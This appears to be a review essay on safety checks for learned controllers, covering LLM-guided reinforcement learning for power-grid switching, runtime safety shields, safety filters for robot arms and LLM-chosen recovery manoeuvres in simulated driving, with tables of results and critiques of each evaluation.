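An electricity grid has too many states to list, but a simulator can calculate what one switching action would do. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to check a language model's suggestions during training. The policy moves power lines between two connection points inside a substation, which changes how power flows through the grid.

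The policy learns from stored records of states, actions and results. Every 200 training steps, the software picks out records with low rewards. For each one, Qwen2.5-7B receives the overloaded lines, the abnormal voltages and the failed action, then proposes a different switch. The simulator runs the proposal from the same state, and the software stores the true result beside the original record.

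The simulator therefore protects the policy from false claims about an action's effects. If Qwen proposes a harmful switch, the policy learns that it was harmful. But the simulator tests only the next step and can't correct for differences between the simulated grid and a real one. In operation, the policy runs without Qwen, and nothing in the design checks the policy's actions.

The tests used two simulated grids. Each rate is the percentage of time steps with at least one overloaded line or abnormal voltage, and survival is the average number of 5-minute steps before an episode ended.

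| Grid and controller | Overload | Voltage violation | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-bus: ordinary learned policy | 2.486% | 7.073% | 518 |
| 36-bus: physics heuristic, no language model | 0.451% | 3.986% | 514 |
| 36-bus: full system | 0.817% | 1.441% | 1,028 |
| 118-bus: ordinary learned policy | 1.033% | 4.341% | 92 |
| 118-bus: physics heuristic, no language model | 0.942% | 4.982% | 69 |
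| 118-bus: full system | 0.418% | 1.731% | 357 |

The physics heuristic is the most useful comparison because it fills the same role as Qwen. It lists a few actions that should relieve overloaded lines, simulates each one and stores the best. On the smaller grid, it had fewer overloads than the full system but had more voltage violations and survived for a much shorter time. It chose actions for their effect on overloads, so a heuristic that also scored voltage would be a fairer comparison. There is also no version with the full system's safety training but without suggestions.

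The low violation rates can hide grid collapses, because a collapse is the worst outcome but adds hardly anything to a percentage of time steps. On the larger grid, the full system survived for an average of 30 hours, well short of the time limit, so most episodes must have ended early. The survival figure for the smaller grid is puzzling, because 1,028 steps is longer than the 864-step test episodes that Zhang and colleagues describe.

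Training with Qwen took 35 hours instead of 5, but Qwen isn't used in operation, so it can't delay or mislead the controller then. *Grid-Agent* (2025) keeps the language model in the decision process. It runs the model's plan on a copy of the network and checks whether the plan resolves the violations without creating new ones.

### Guarding the base policy directly

If a simulator can test a language model's action, it can usually test the policy's action too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) did this without a language model. It simulated each action one step ahead and blocked any that would overload a line. After a forced line outage, the average survival of a PPO policy rose from 50 to 158 steps out of 200. But the highest line load still averaged 114% of the limit with the check, since blocking an action doesn't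 help much if doing nothing also leads to an overload. This is weak evidence because it comes from 20 episodes in a preprint that still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger theoretical support for filtering actions. It considers a perfect safety filter, which changes an action only if the action could lead to a state where failure may become unavoidable. Behind this filter, no policy can cause a failure, and a safe policy acts as it would without the filter. The best policy behind the filter is therefore as good as the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that converges will find it, and the filter also keeps the system safe during training.

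With such a filter, a language model isn't needed for safety and can't improve on the best performance the policy will eventually reach, though it might still speed up learning. The theorem also assumes that the environment's rules never change and that a perfect filter exists. Both assumptions may not hold when unfamiliar events occur.

Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a nearly perfect check on simulated robot arms. The base policies were vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into movements, rather than small reinforcement-learning policies. An exact copy of the simulator ran the policy's next half-second of movement. If this movement broke a safety rule, such as by tilting a carried object too far or pressing too hard, the software tried 15 alternatives from the same policy. If all of them were unsafe, it tried two fixed movements that lifted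 the arm.

On one set of tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. Most of the safety gain remained when the system tried only the two lifting movements, without choosing among the policy's alternatives. This version came within 3.5 percentage points of the full system's safety on these tasks, and within 0.8 points on another set.

Learned checks did much worse. Bolla trained predictors on 46,202 decisions and measured how often each one rated an unsafe case as riskier than a safe one, where guessing gives 50%. Across all situations, the best predictors reached 86%. But a predictor that never received the proposed action did equally well, so the score mostly measured how dangerous the situation was. Comparing actions within the same situation gave only 55 to 56%. SARAD's predictor could have the same weakness, given how Wu and colleagues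 labelled its examples.

The exact check isn't ready for a real robot. When the first movement was unsafe, the check took 5 to 8 seconds, but the robot needed a decision every quarter of a second. It also depended on precise positions. On one set of tasks, a median position error of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain.

### What the language model can add to a check

A check can only choose among the actions it receives. In about 43% of the cases where Bolla's main policy proposed an unsafe movement, none of 64 alternatives from the same policy was safe. Another source of actions, such as a language model, could help in those cases.

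*AutoAgent0* (2026) tests this idea in simulated driving. The base policy is SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end planner, though the paper doesn't describe it as trained by reinforcement learning. Fixed rules check each planned path for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, Claude Opus 5 chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or steering around an obstacle. The same rules check that manoeuvre, and Opus can revise it if it fails the check.

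| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With random recovery manoeuvres | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| With manoeuvres chosen by Opus | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| With manoeuvres chosen and revised by Opus | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The check alone cut collisions by 79%, but fewer routes succeeded because the car often had no acceptable way forward. Better scene detection improved both measures. Part of that improvement may come from a vision-language model, which helps confirm what the sensors detect.

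Recovery with Opus then raised success by 9.4 percentage points but added 9.5 collisions per 100 routes, or about one extra collision for every extra successful route. Few people would accept that on a real road if the car could stop and wait for help instead. Opus did choose better than chance, since random manoeuvres caused more collisions and didn't raise success. Opus got the car moving again, while the safety came from the check and the better detection.

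The extra collisions also show that the check isn't reliable. Replacing the detected scene with the simulator's true one still left 0.110 collisions per route, so some manoeuvres that passed the rules were dangerous even without detection errors.

A language model could also help decide what the check should look for. Rules about collisions and lane keeping will allow a path that blocks an ambulance, because none of them covers ambulances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter that accepts its constraint in words, so a new constraint does not necessarily require a new filter. The filter reduced collisions in simulated robot tasks, but it was less reliable with camera images than with exact object positions, and collision rates on two of the tasks remained high. A language model could supply such a constraint once, and the filter could then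 apply it at every step without waiting for the language model again. However, if the language model left out an important constraint, the filter would not check for it and could let a dangerous action through.
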